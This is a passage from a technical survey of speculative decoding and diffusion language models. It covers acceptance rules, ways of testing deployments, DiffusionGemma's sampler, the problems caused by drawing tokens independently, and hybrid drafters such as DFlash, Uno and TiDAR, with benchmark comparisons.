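When the target models the language well, r_p is small and acceptance depends almost entirely on how well the drafter models it. The formula is less informative about languages in which the target is weak. Sandler and colleagues retrained only the drafter, giving more weight to the languages it predicted worst, and improved their measure of fairness by an average of 12%. They kept the target frozen, so the output distribution did not change.

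Ma's team found similar gaps with current drafters, all of which had fewer tokens accepted in conversation than in code. One drafter built for a programming model gained 5.9 tokens per check on code and 2.0 to 3.0 on conversation. The team also had models continue news articles in English and in Romansh, a language with few speakers. On two models, the multi-token prediction heads trained together with the model kept 81–84% of their English accepted length in Romansh, while drafters trained afterwards kept only 70%. This fits the idea that a head trained with the model is trained on the same rare languages as the model. The comparison uses only 7 to 11 usable answers per model and drafter.

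The uneven pace can also leak information. The text is independent of the drafter's state, but the number of tokens accepted per pass depends on how predictable the text was. Many services send tokens as soon as they are ready, so an eavesdropper can see this pattern in the timing and size of encrypted messages. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) showed in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* that the pattern can help identify which of a known set of questions a user asked. Sending tokens in larger groups weakened the signal. Padding every message to a fixed size nearly removed it but made each payload 230 times as large.

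### Testing a deployment

No single test covers all these failures. The easiest test is Chordiya's check of the acceptance rule on artificial distributions, and vLLM has a similar test for its sampler. The next step is to run the complete program on tiny artificial models. Chordiya replaced the neural networks with fixed tables of probabilities over 48 tokens, and checked that greedy decoding gave identical sequences with drafts of one, two, four and eight tokens. Such models run fast enough that a developer can also compare the frequencies of pairs and triples of tokens, which would expose combinations like "San York".

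For the real model, comparing greedy outputs with and without acceleration in 32-bit precision separates bugs from rounding. *Free Draft-and-Verification* (2025), which describes a parallel decoder for diffusion models, ran this test and checked its drafts one at a time so that both runs used the same kernels. All outputs matched under these conditions, where a mismatch would have pointed to a bug.

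Production systems rarely run this way, so a test under production settings needs a different standard. The tester can run ordinary decoding twice under different loads, measure how often the outputs diverge, and check whether drafting makes them diverge more often. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, Zhang, Dey and colleagues found that ordinary decoding in batches of four matched single requests 92.9% of the time. Their two corrected speculative programs matched 92.3% and 95.0% of the time, so these mismatches do not indicate a fault. The point of divergence helps diagnose faults. Texts that differ from the first token suggest wrong position numbers, while texts that start correctly and then become repetitive suggest damaged keys and values.

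Greedy tests can't detect a wrong q, a missing top-k filter or a lenient rule that only applies to sampling. Finding these requires sampling the same prompt many times at the production temperature. A prompt with a few short possible answers is preferable because the tester can count how often each complete answer appears. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in one answer's frequency from 60% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 1,500 samples from each system. A shift from 60% to 59% requires about 38,000. Passing the test therefore only shows that any difference on the tested prompts is probably small.

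All of these comparisons need access to the reference model with drafting switched off. Server operators and people running open weights have this access. Customers who use a closed model only through a provider's interface usually do not, so they have to rely on the provider's statement that its acceptance rule is exact.

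## How diffusion language models generate text

All the methods so far either aim to reproduce the text of a left-to-right model or start from such a model. A diffusion language model instead learns to repair damaged text. It generates new text by starting with a fully damaged block and repairing it over several steps.

### Learning to repair text

Developers damage the training text in one of two ways. Masked diffusion replaces tokens with a mask symbol, and uniform diffusion replaces them with random tokens from the vocabulary. In both methods, the training program picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token independently with probability t. At t = 0.3, "She moved to New York last year" might become "She ___ to New ___ last year" with masks, or "She violin to New seven last year" with random tokens.

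A masked model learns to predict the missing tokens from the intact ones on both sides. Its training loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,x_t^i = \text{mask}} \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right].$$

Here x₀ is the original text, x_t is the damaged version, and E is the average over texts, noise levels and random damage. Dividing by t keeps heavily damaged texts from dominating. A 100-token text has about 10 masks at t = 0.1 and about 90 at t = 0.9, but after the division both count as 100 tokens. *Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with this weighting, the loss is an upper limit on the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the original text. A left-to-right model's loss equals this negative logarithm.

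In uniform diffusion, damaged tokens are not marked, so the model has to identify the wrong tokens as well as predict the correct ones. DiffusionGemma uses uniform diffusion. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, its loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to the original tokens at all 256 positions in a block, damaged or not. The model bases these probabilities on the damaged block, the stored keys and values of the earlier text, and the self-conditioning signal from the previous step.

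The type of damage determines whether a model can correct itself. An ordinary masked model never changes a position once it has filled it, so a mistake stays in the context of every later prediction. A uniform model predicts every token again at every step, but it is harder to train, partly because random tokens look nothing like the mistakes a model makes. In *DMax*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied standard uniform training to LLaDA-2.0-mini, an open masked model, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 92.6% to 68.7%.

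Training the model to correct its own wrong guesses worked better. A second change blended the vector of each guessed token with the vector of the mask symbol, in proportion to the model's uncertainty, and passed the result to the next step. With both changes, the model generated 5.48 tokens per pass instead of 2.04 and still scored 92.1%.

### DiffusionGemma's sampler

O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026. DeepMind's team started from the finished weights of a Gemma 4 model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. Converting it into a diffusion model took less than 10% as many tokens as training Gemma 4.

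The converted weights do two jobs. With ordinary left-to-right attention, they read the prompt and the finished text and store their keys and values. With attention in both directions, they repair the current block. The sampler works as follows:

1. It fills 256 positions with random tokens and sets the self-conditioning signal to zero.
2. One forward pass gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every position. The sampler sharpens these distributions with a temperature that starts at 0.8 and would reach 0.4 after 48 steps.
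3. It calculates the entropy of each distribution, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. If the average is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step, the block is finished and consists of those tokens.
4. Otherwise, the sampler draws a token at every position. It keeps the tokens with the lowest entropy, up to a total budget of 0.1, and replaces all the others with new random tokens.
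5. It computes the new self-conditioning signal and returns to step 2.

The sampler runs for at most 48 steps per block. It then freezes the block, runs one left-to-right pass to store the block's keys and values, and starts on the next 256 positions. It needs about 12 steps per block on average, or roughly 20 tokens per forward pass. Easy or predictable text takes fewer steps. The average was 9 on GSM8K and 17 on Codeforces programming contests.

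A token that the sampler keeps in step 4 is not final, because the next pass predicts all 256 positions again. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded the sampler's decisions for 600 texts. The sampler reversed its acceptance of a position an average of 7.5 times per text, but never did so in 220 of the texts.

The self-conditioning signal is

$$z = \text{FFW}(\hat{p}\,E),$$

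where p̂ contains the probabilities at every position, E contains one vector per vocabulary entry, and FFW is a small neural network. The product p̂E is an average of the vocabulary's vectors, weighted by probability. If the model is undecided between "New" and "Los", the block can hold only one of these words, or a random token, but the signal contains a mixture of both. The next step can therefore refine the earlier prediction instead of starting again.

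### The independence problem

Within a step, the sampler draws each token independently of the others, so it can produce words that don't belong together. Suppose two positions should read "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. Even a model that has learned these probabilities exactly will produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time if it draws both words at once. A left-to-right model avoids this because it draws the second word after it has fixed the first.

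Better training can't solve the problem, as Webb, Shidani and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion*, show by splitting the error into two parts. Let p be the correct joint distribution for a group of positions, p_i the correct distribution at position i alone, and π_i the distribution that the model uses there. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p\ \Big\|\ \prod_i \pi_i\Big) = \Big[\sum_i H(p_i) - H(p)\Big] + \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\ \|\ \pi_i).$$

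H is entropy, and D_KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The last sum contains the model's errors at single positions, which training can reduce to zero. The bracket, called the total correlation, measures only how strongly the correct tokens depend on one another. It is zero only when the positions are independent. In the example, each position has an entropy of 0.69, as does the pair, so the total correlation is 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69.

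Always taking the most likely token doesn't help either. Suppose the correct answers are "New York" (30%), "New Orleans" (30%) and "Mexico City" (40%). The most likely first word is "New" and the most likely second word is "City", so the sampler writes "New City". *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same wrong answer to illustrate the problem.

A model that can revise its tokens may fix a mismatched pair such as "New Angeles" in a later step, but if it changes both words at once, it gets "Los York". Even when such repairs succeed, the model may still generate "New York" and "Los Angeles" in the wrong proportions.

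Webb's team demonstrated this with an artificial task whose distribution they could calculate. Each text contains nine random digits, ten commands and a total. Eight of the commands move to the next digit, and two add the current digit to the total. All the texts the trained model generated were valid and had the right total, but the token frequencies were 29 times as far from the correct ones as chance would explain.

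The cause was that the sampler filled the most predictable positions first, so it wrote the commands before the digits. Exactly two commands must be additions, so the commands depend on one another, and ten independent draws break this rule 70% of the time. The digits are independent, so the sampler could have safely written them all at once at the start. When the researchers had it do so and then write the rest one token at a time, the same model's frequencies differed from the correct ones by no more than chance would explain.

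### More steps, confidence thresholds and distillation

The simplest remedy is to write fewer tokens per step. If the sampler writes "New" first, "York" becomes certain in the next pass. Kang, Galim and colleagues proved that, with the best grouping of tokens into steps, the unavoidable error never increases with more steps and reaches zero at one token per step.

Writing even two tokens per step can reduce accuracy. In theory, an ideal model asked to put ten items in a random order has a 0.04% chance of giving a valid answer if it writes all ten at once, 25% if it writes two per step, and 100% if it writes one. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) tested Dream, a 7-billion-parameter masked model, on GSM8K. It solved 68.9% of the problems at one token per step, 58.5% at two and 35.0% at four.

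A confidence threshold lets the number of tokens filled per step vary. In Fast-dLLM, the sampler fills every position whose most likely token has a probability above 0.9. If there is none, it fills the most confident position. Wu's team proved that if the most likely tokens at n positions each have a probability above 1 − ε, and (n + 1)ε is at most 1, then together they form the most likely combination, so greedy decoding can safely fill them all at once. At a threshold of 0.9, this guarantee covers up to nine tokens at a time. With this rule, LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked model, gained 3.25 tokens per step on GSM8K, while its score went from 79.3% to 79.2%.

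The theorem doesn't cover larger groups, and Kang's team describes a task on which decoding them together fails. The model must copy a list and replace any one item. With 20 items, each has a 95% chance of staying the same, so all of them pass the threshold at once and the sampler copies the list unchanged.

DiffusionGemma's entropy budget limits the total correlation directly. The entropy of a group is at least as large as that of its most uncertain position, so

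$$\sum_i H(p_i) - H(p)\ \leq\ \sum_i H(p_i) - \max_i H(p_i).$$

The right-hand side is the combined entropy of all positions except the most uncertain one, and the sampler keeps it within a limit of 0.1. In the example with two cities, both positions have an entropy of 0.69. The sampler can settle one word, because the most uncertain position doesn't count towards the limit, but settling both would exceed it, so it leaves the other for a later step. The limit assumes that the model's predictions are correct, and it applies to probabilities that the temperature has already sharpened, so they look more certain than the model is.

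Any such rule sometimes delays tokens unnecessarily. If a car may be red or blue and its driver a man or a woman, the two positions have the same entropies as in the city example, but drawing both at once is harmless. Webb and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the distributions at single positions can distinguish the two cases.

Distillation trains a model to do in a few steps what it previously did in many. After its first round of fine-tuning, DiffusionGemma wrote good answers with up to 192 steps per block. When DeepMind's team limited it to 48 steps, it often started reasoning sensibly and then kept repeating the same tokens. The repetition made its predictions very certain, which triggered the stopping rule early.

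In a second round, the model generated answers slowly and served as its own teacher. The training rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer steps. Tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and the average score on a science test and a programming test rose by 10 points.

The training also made the model's predictions more certain, which probably explains much of the speed. A model that always answers "New York" can safely write both words at once, but it no longer gives the answer "Los Angeles", which the original model gave half the time. Distillation can therefore avoid contradictory tokens by narrowing the distribution, without learning to sample from the original one in parallel. The answers also became almost half as long, which saves time but loses some of the benefit of longer reasoning, and allowing more than 48 steps now helps little. In rare cases, the model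 still gets stuck repeating a word such as "the".

Another remedy is to have left-to-right weights check the tokens that a diffusion model proposes, as Sahoo and colleagues do in Uno.

### Writing without a left-to-right reference

Attention in both directions lets later words influence earlier ones. DeepMind's team asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, both with reasoning mode switched off, to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 had to write an answer before doing any of the working. It wrote −1, worked through the steps, and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma's leading answer was also −1 at first, but as it developed the working in the same block, the answer changed to −15 and then to −25. Its finished text contained only the correct result.

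Sudoku is more demanding because a digit in one corner can depend on digits anywhere in the grid. The released model solved none of the test puzzles. After fine-tuning on Sudoku, it solved 84% and needed 11 steps per block instead of 41.

This freedom applies only within the current block. DiffusionGemma's answers with reasoning average about 4,000 tokens, or 16 blocks. The model can correct a mistake from three blocks earlier only in the text that follows, as a left-to-right model would.

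A diffusion language model has no left-to-right reference to match, so its sampler settings help determine what it writes. The probability of a finished text is also hard to calculate, because many different sequences of intermediate blocks can lead to it. The frequency tests that can detect a faulty speculative decoder therefore have no obvious counterpart here, and developers judge diffusion models mainly by their benchmark scores.

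Running DiffusionGemma's weights left to right helps to separate the effect of the conversion from the effect of generating by diffusion. All three columns show results with reasoning switched on:

| Test | Diffusion mode | Same weights, left to right | Original Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| BigBench EH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
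| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |

On AIME, diffusion mode scored 19.2 points below Gemma 4. The changed weights account for 4.1 of these points, and the switch from writing left to right to diffusion accounts for the other 15.1. In programming, the changed weights caused most of the loss. On the two easiest tests, diffusion mode did about as well as the same weights writing left to right.

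Part of the gap may come from shorter reasoning. Over seven tests, the average output was 4,001 tokens in diffusion mode, 5,184 with the same weights generating left to right, and 7,207 for Gemma 4. DeepMind's team also blames the short conversion, training that favoured speed, and design choices inherited from Gemma 4, none of which are inherent to diffusion. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, scored 91.7 on AIME 2026, higher than Gemma 4. But its size is not public, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much diffusion lowers the scores of a model of a given size.

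### The drift back to left-to-right order

A diffusion model can fill its positions in any order, but in practice many models work roughly from left to right. Li, Muhtar and colleagues measured how often a model filled the leftmost position still missing, which would be 100% of the time in strict left-to-right order. When the models first filled the positions they were most confident about, the share was 92% for Dream and 73% for LLaDA. With Fast-dLLM's faster sampler, it rose to 94% for Dream and 87% for LLaDA. When the models had to fill positions in random order, their accuracy on mathematics problems collapsed.

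They attribute this left-to-right tendency to the training data. Using a left-to-right model, they measured how much easier each part of a text is to predict when the earlier parts are known. Knowing the earlier parts helped a lot in ordinary web text, and in long mathematical solutions it helped more as the solution went on. Training on such solutions raised LLaDA's left-to-right share from 73% to 81%, but Dream's rose only from 92% to 93%.

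To test this explanation, Li's team trained Dream on examples that each contained three separate solutions to a problem, followed by a summary, and had it write all three solutions in parallel. At four tokens per step, it solved 60.9% of GSM8K problems, versus 46.5% after training on the same solutions in the usual sequential format. This suggests that the data matters, but some of the gain came from having several attempts to compare, since even at one token per step the score was 83.6% with three solutions and 75.4% with one. The experiments also don't show whether the order is merely a convention of written reasoning. In many calculations, the order is necessary because a later step needs the result of an earlier one.

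Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, found that working from left to right barely slows these models. They tracked four masked models and noted when each position's best token first passed the 0.9 threshold. For 60–64% of positions, the best token passed it only once at most seven positions separated them from the leftmost gap. The models were rarely confident enough to fill positions far ahead of the gap. A sampler that filled only an unbroken run of confident positions from the leftmost gap gained at least 92% as many tokens per pass as one that could fill positions anywhere.

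The order had a large effect on accuracy. With one of the two prompts that Makarov's team tried, and a single window of 256 positions, LLaDA solved these shares of GSM8K problems:

| Positions the sampler fills | One token per step | Several tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident, anywhere | 36.2% | 35.5% |
| Leftmost | 82.2% | 82.3% |

The low scores came from filling positions before the text to their left existed. In particular, LLaDA often placed the end-of-text marker too early and then had to fit its answer into the space before it. Allowing the marker only at the leftmost gap raised the score from 35.5% to 57.4%. The independence problem can't explain the low scores, because writing several tokens at once did no harm here. School mathematics problems have one right answer, and a threshold of 0.9 leaves few real alternatives that could clash.

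These results also show that the drift depends on the settings. Li's team made LLaDA fill short blocks one after another, which forces some left-to-right order. In Makarov's tests with wide windows, LLaDA wrote about three quarters of its tokens while at least one position to their left was still empty.

DiffusionGemma falls in between. Asaria and colleagues compared each token's position with the step at which the sampler first accepted it, using a rank correlation where 1 means strict left-to-right order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.60 for mathematics, programming, factual questions and open-ended requests, and about zero for JSON, a data format with a fixed structure. For mathematics, it rose to 0.91 when they grouped the tokens into stretches of 64. The model therefore tends to settle the beginning of a block before its end, but settles nearby tokens in a fairly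 loose order. Unlike the four models in Makarov's study, it can also revise a word it wrote too early.

### The return of continuous diffusion

Masked and uniform diffusion corrupt text by replacing whole tokens. Continuous diffusion turns each token into a vector, then adds random noise to the vector's numbers, much as image generators add noise to pixels. The model learns to remove the noise, and at the end of generation the program converts each vector back into a token.

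Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind, who worked on two such models in 2022, traces their history in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). Researchers largely abandoned the approach after 2023. One likely reason is that a study that year found that a continuous model needed 64 times as much training computation as a left-to-right model to reach the same quality. Researchers returned to the approach in a series of papers in 2026, and two of these, on RePlaid and LangFlow, report that continuous diffusion now rivals masked and uniform diffusion.

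Dieleman believes the main attraction of continuous models is that they are easier to distil into very few steps. A masked model that generates all its text in one step has to sample each token independently. A continuous model starts from random vectors, and a distilled version, called a flow map, learns to jump from this noise to the finished text. All positions can depend on the same noise. For example, the model could learn to write "New York" when a certain number in the noise is positive and "Los Angeles" when it is negative. It could then produce both cities with the right frequencies in a single step, without mixing them up. In practice, learning all such dependencies in one jump is still hard for a network of limited size.

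No single design dominates yet, and Dieleman warns that results in the field are hard to compare. Many papers score generated text by the probability a left-to-right model assigns to it, and a diffusion model can improve that score simply by producing less varied text.

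## Combining diffusion drafts with left-to-right verification

The acceptance rule of speculative decoding works with any drafter, so a diffusion model can propose a whole block of tokens at once, and a left-to-right model can then keep or replace them in order. When independently drawn tokens don't fit together, this slows generation but doesn't damage the text.

Developers have built several hybrids of diffusion drafting and left-to-right verification, and they call many of them lossless. With an exact acceptance rule, the output follows the distribution of the model that checks the drafts, which isn't always the model the developers started from.

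### How checking repairs an independent draft

Suppose again that the text should continue with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The drafter assigns each word the correct probability but draws both words at once, independently of each other, so it proposes each of the four combinations a quarter of the time.

The target model gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, as the drafter does, so the program always keeps the first word. If that word is "New", the target gives "York" a probability of 1, while the drafter gave it 0.5. The program therefore keeps "York" whenever it comes up. It always rejects "Angeles", and the replacement can only be "York":

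| Draft | How often | Second word | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 25% | kept | New York |
| New Angeles | 25% | replaced | New York |
| Los Angeles | 25% | kept | Los Angeles |
| Los York | 25% | replaced | Los Angeles |

Each city appears half the time, as it should. When the program keeps both words, it also gains a bonus token, so half of the rounds add three tokens and the other half add two.

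As long as the drafter draws its words independently, better training can't raise this average of 2.5, because the drafter already has the right frequencies at each position. A left-to-right drafter would always propose "York" after "New". A tree of drafts can also help, because if it offers both "York" and "Angeles" after "New", one of them always passes. But the drafter rates "New York" and "New Angeles" as equally likely, so its probabilities don't show which branches are worth checking, and a longer block has many more useless combinations.

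### Drafts that take several denoising steps

*Speculative Diffusion Decoding* (Christopher, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual small left-to-right drafter with a masked diffusion model. Its method, SpecDiff, sets the number of denoising steps separately from the draft length, so a longer draft takes little extra time. More steps produce better drafts but take longer. The original target model then checks the draft in the usual way. A drafter that has not been fine-tuned to match the target tends to do badly at the start of a text, so SpecDiff can use ordinary speculative decoding for the first few tokens.

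The acceptance test needs the probability with which the drafter chose each token. After several denoising steps, this is hard to calculate because many different intermediate blocks could have led to the same draft. The program can avoid averaging over them by using the probabilities from the last step, given the block that entered it. This works because that block is part of the drafter's state, and the output doesn't depend on that state as long as q is the distribution the drafter actually sampled from. SpecDiff's algorithm uses these final-step probabilities in the standard test.

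Once a masked drafter fills a position, it does not change it in later steps. In the last step, a token filled earlier has a probability of 1, so the program must treat it as a guess without probabilities and accept it with probability p(x). Using the lower probability from the step in which the drafter filled the position would accept more drafts. This is safe if the drafter fills positions from left to right, but not if it fills a later position first.

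For example, suppose a car can be red or blue and its driver can be a man or a woman, and each of the four combinations should appear 25% of the time. The drafter picks the driver first, at random, and then always picks "red" for "man" and "blue" for "woman". If the program tests the driver with the original probability of 0.5, "red" with "man" and "blue" with "woman" each appear 37.5% of the time, and the other two combinations each appear 12.5% of the time. Once the program has kept "red", however, the drafted driver must be "man", so the probability to use is 1. Testing the driver with q = 1 restores 25% for every combination.

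Each token on its own has the right frequency even under the faulty rule, so a test that counts single tokens would miss the mistake. A drafter avoids the problem if it redraws every position in its last step or takes only one step.

SpecDiff-2, a later version, uses a much larger diffusion model as the drafter and trains it to agree with the target. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) reports that such drafters can have 7 billion parameters. The target accepts long stretches of their drafts, but running them takes so much time and memory that much of the gain is lost. The target still checks the drafts, so it remains the reference.

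### DFlash: a small drafter that reads the target's features

DFlash reduces the drafter to a few layers and the drafting to one denoising step. To make up for the drafter's small size, it supplies information from inside the target model. *DScale* (2026) describes the usual configuration for Qwen3-8B, in which the drafter has five layers and about a billion parameters. A round works as follows:

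1. The target has processed the text so far and produced one new token, called the anchor. The program has saved the target's hidden states from five layers, spread from near the bottom to near the top, and a small projection combines them into one vector per token.
2. The drafter receives the anchor followed by 15 masks. Every layer of the drafter can look up the target's combined vectors through attention, as additional keys and values. One pass predicts all 15 tokens, with attention in both directions inside the block.
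3. The target processes the anchor and the 15 drafts in one pass. The program then applies the usual acceptance rule.
4. The replacement or bonus token becomes the next anchor, and the checking pass has already produced the hidden states for the tokens before it.

*DynaDFlash* (2026), a later variant, adds a small gate that weights the target's hidden states before the projection combines them. Such changes affect only the drafter, so they can't alter the output distribution.

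Training imitates this situation. The target model first writes answers to about 800,000 prompts. The training program picks random tokens in these answers as anchors, masks the tokens that follow each anchor, and trains the drafter to predict them. Early positions count more in the loss because a wrong token makes every later drafted token in the block useless. The target's weights stay frozen.

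For Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding and reasoning switched off, DFlash added 6.0 to 7.9 tokens per round on mathematics and programming problems. EAGLE-3 added 3.0 to 3.7, even with a 60-token tree. However, Tencent had trained that EAGLE-3 drafter, on different data. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, where they trained DFlash on the same data as the official EAGLE-3 drafter:

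| Test | EAGLE-3, 10 tokens to check | EAGLE-3, 60 tokens to check | DFlash, block of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.49 | 4.55 | 4.32 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 3.62 | 4.65 | 4.91 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 3.11 | 4.07 | 3.73 |

DFlash gained more per round than EAGLE-3 when both had about the same number of tokens to check. EAGLE-3 could roughly match it only by checking six times as many.

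Parallel drafting is somewhat less accurate than left-to-right drafting. Chen's team built two five-layer drafters for Qwen3-4B that used the target's features in every layer. One wrote its drafts left to right and the other filled the whole block at once. The left-to-right drafter gained 4.8 tokens per round on GSM8K and 3.4 in conversation, compared with 4.2 and 3.0 for the parallel one. The parallel drafter was still faster overall because it needed only one pass per block, while the other needed one per token. Supplying the target's features only at the input, as EAGLE-3 does, reduced the parallel drafter's gain on GSM8K from 4.2 to 3.5.

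The number of tokens gained per round on reasoning traces varies between studies. Chen and colleagues trained drafters on such traces and measured 4.7 to 5.1 tokens per round for Qwen3-8B at temperature 1. Sahoo and colleagues measured 2.5 to 3.2 on similar tests with reasoning switched on, using the publicly released drafter. Its developers recommend switching reasoning off, so it had probably not been trained on traces. Context length may also matter. A DFlash drafter for another Qwen model gained 4.9 tokens per round in contexts of 4,000 tokens, the length it was trained on, but 3.6 in contexts of 16,000. It gained 6.1 after brief training on longer texts.

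### Uno: drafting weights added to a frozen model

Uno doesn't use a separate drafter. It adds a pair of small matrices, called a LoRA adapter, to every weight matrix of a left-to-right model. The product of the pair adjusts the original matrix when the adapter is on. For Qwen3-8B, the adapters contain 0.35 billion parameters, about 4% of the model. The program can switch them on for some positions and off for others within the same pass. With a block size of B, a round takes two passes:

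1. The program appends B − 1 random tokens to the text and runs the model. At the last real token, the adapters are off, so the model computes its ordinary next-token distribution. The program draws a token from it, which needs no checking.
2. At the random tokens, the adapters are on. In the same pass, the model predicts what should stand in the following B − 1 places, and the program draws all these drafts independently.
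3. The program runs the model again over the new tokens with all adapters off, then keeps or replaces the drafts by the usual rule.

Each round adds at least two tokens (the one from step 1 and a replacement for the first draft token) and at most B + 1. Each round runs the large model twice, so Uno never needs more passes than ordinary decoding.

The drafter's predictions depend on the random tokens it starts from. Because these tokens are part of its state, the acceptance test can use the probabilities given them. Sahoo and colleagues use the acceptance rule from Leviathan's team unchanged. For a single user, the drafter proposes a tree instead of one sequence. The program takes the 32 most likely tokens at each position, ranks their combinations much as EAGLE-2 does, and submits the best 32 branches.

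Only the adapters change during training. The main part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{TV}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{v} \left| q_i(v) - p_i(v) \right|,$$

where i runs over the positions in a block and v over the vocabulary. The inner sum is twice the total variation distance between the drafter and the target, so reducing it directly raises the acceptance rate. Using this loss alone gave 2.39 tokens per pass, compared with 2.23 for a more common loss based on the divergence D_KL.

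In Sahoo's tests of Qwen3-8B at temperature 1, with reasoning on and the best settings for one user, Uno added 5.97 tokens per round, compared with 3.48 for EAGLE-3 and 2.74 for DFlash. This comparison overstates Uno's advantage because its drafter is as large as the target. Uno gained about 3.0 tokens per pass of the large model, only slightly more than DFlash, although DFlash also has to run its smaller drafter.

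Sahoo's team trained the adapters on OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning examples. When they fine-tuned the whole Qwen model on the same collection, its HumanEval score fell from 94.4% to 77.8% and its AIME 2025 score from 70.7% to 53.3%. Training the drafter on this data did no such harm, because the original weights still decided which tokens to keep. Averaged over 12 tests, an early version of Uno scored 76.4% and the original Qwen model 76.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

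The left-to-right weights can also change while the drafting adapters stay the same. Sahoo and colleagues trained another Uno model by reinforcement learning, updating only the left-to-right weights. The old adapters still worked, and the average fell only from 2.25 to 2.10 tokens per pass, though on GSM8K it fell further, from 2.66 to 1.95. The generated texts still followed the distribution of the current left-to-right weights, so the training attempts were samples from the model being trained.

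### Models that check their own drafts after conversion

Fu and colleagues used a single set of weights for both jobs in Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. They started from Ministral 3, a family of left-to-right models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. First, they continued ordinary next-token training on a trillion tokens. Then they trained on another 300 billion with a combined loss,

$$L = L_{\text{left-to-right}} + 0.3 \times L_{\text{diffusion}}.$$

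Each training text appears twice in the same pass. In the clean copy, each token can use only the tokens before it, so the model learns to predict the next token without seeing it. The damaged copy has some tokens masked in each block, and the tokens there can use their whole block and the clean text before it. The losses from both copies update the same weights.

Keeping the next-token loss also helped the diffusion mode, raising its average score from 62.8% to 70.3% in a smaller experiment with 25 billion tokens. Fu's team thinks the loss teaches the model the left-to-right structure of language, which it learns less efficiently from diffusion training alone.

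The finished model can write left to right, denoise blocks like other diffusion models, or use self-speculation. In its simplest form, self-speculation takes two passes per round. The first pass drafts a block of tokens by filling in masks, using attention in both directions. The second processes the draft with left-to-right attention, and the program keeps the longest prefix that matches the model's next-token predictions, plus one more token.

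The passes use different attention patterns but the same weights, unless the developer adds an adapter for drafting. Fu and colleagues trained such an adapter with 36 million parameters, about 0.4% of the 8-billion-parameter model. The adapter's training loss covers only the accepted drafts and the first rejected one, because the program never uses the predictions after that.

On SPEED-Bench, a set of prompts for comparing drafters, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 5.46 tokens per round without the adapter and 6.82 with it. With the adapter, the average ranged from 4.7 in question answering to 10.1 in multilingual tasks. EAGLE-3 averaged 2.75 on Qwen3-8B, and the multi-token prediction module of another Qwen model averaged 4.24. These results come from different target models, some of which may be easier to predict than others. Each round of self-speculation also takes two full passes,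 so 6.82 tokens per round is only 3.41 per pass.

Self-speculation with greedy decoding should give exactly the text that the same weights would produce left to right. Over ten tests, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.6% in left-to-right mode and 62.8% with self-speculation. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to kernels that round differently when processing one token than when processing several. That is plausible, since some scores rose and others fell, but the drop on the GPQA science questions, from 44.4% to 40.4%, is fairly large. Comparing the texts from both modes in 32-bit precision would show whether rounding explains the whole difference.

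As with Medusa-2, an exact check preserves the output of the retrained model, not that of the original, Ministral 3. The retrained model may be better, since it averaged 63.6% on the ten tests in left-to-right mode, compared with 58.0% for the version of Ministral 3 that its developers trained to follow instructions. But anyone who had tested the original for safety or reliability would still need to test the retrained one.

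### Is TiDAR lossless?

*TiDAR* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had earlier combined drafting and checking in a single pass. Each pass checks the previous pass's drafts with left-to-right attention while preparing the next drafts. Because the number of current drafts that will be accepted isn't yet known, TiDAR fills a separate group of masks for each possible outcome, then selects the matching group after the check. With blocks of 16 tokens, a pass processes 16 drafts and 16 groups of 16 masks, or 272 positions. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion offers a similar single-pass mode.

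Liu's team built TiDAR by continuing to train Qwen models, using 50 billion tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 150 billion for the 8-billion one. They gave the next-token and diffusion losses equal weight. For the diffusion loss, they masked every token instead of a random share, because the drafter always starts from a fully masked block. In the smaller model with eight-token drafts, masking every token raised the average score from 45.7% to 48.9% and the number of tokens generated per pass from 5.2 to 5.5.

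Liu and colleagues say in TiDAR's abstract that it closes the quality gap with left-to-right models, and they call the smaller version's quality "lossless" in the paper. Chen and colleagues later wrote that its quality is not yet lossless, and Sahoo and colleagues classify it as lossy because the conversion changes the weights. There is little dispute about the facts, since Liu and colleagues use "lossless" to describe benchmark scores and acknowledge that ordinary speculative decoding, unlike their method, guarantees the base model's exact output.

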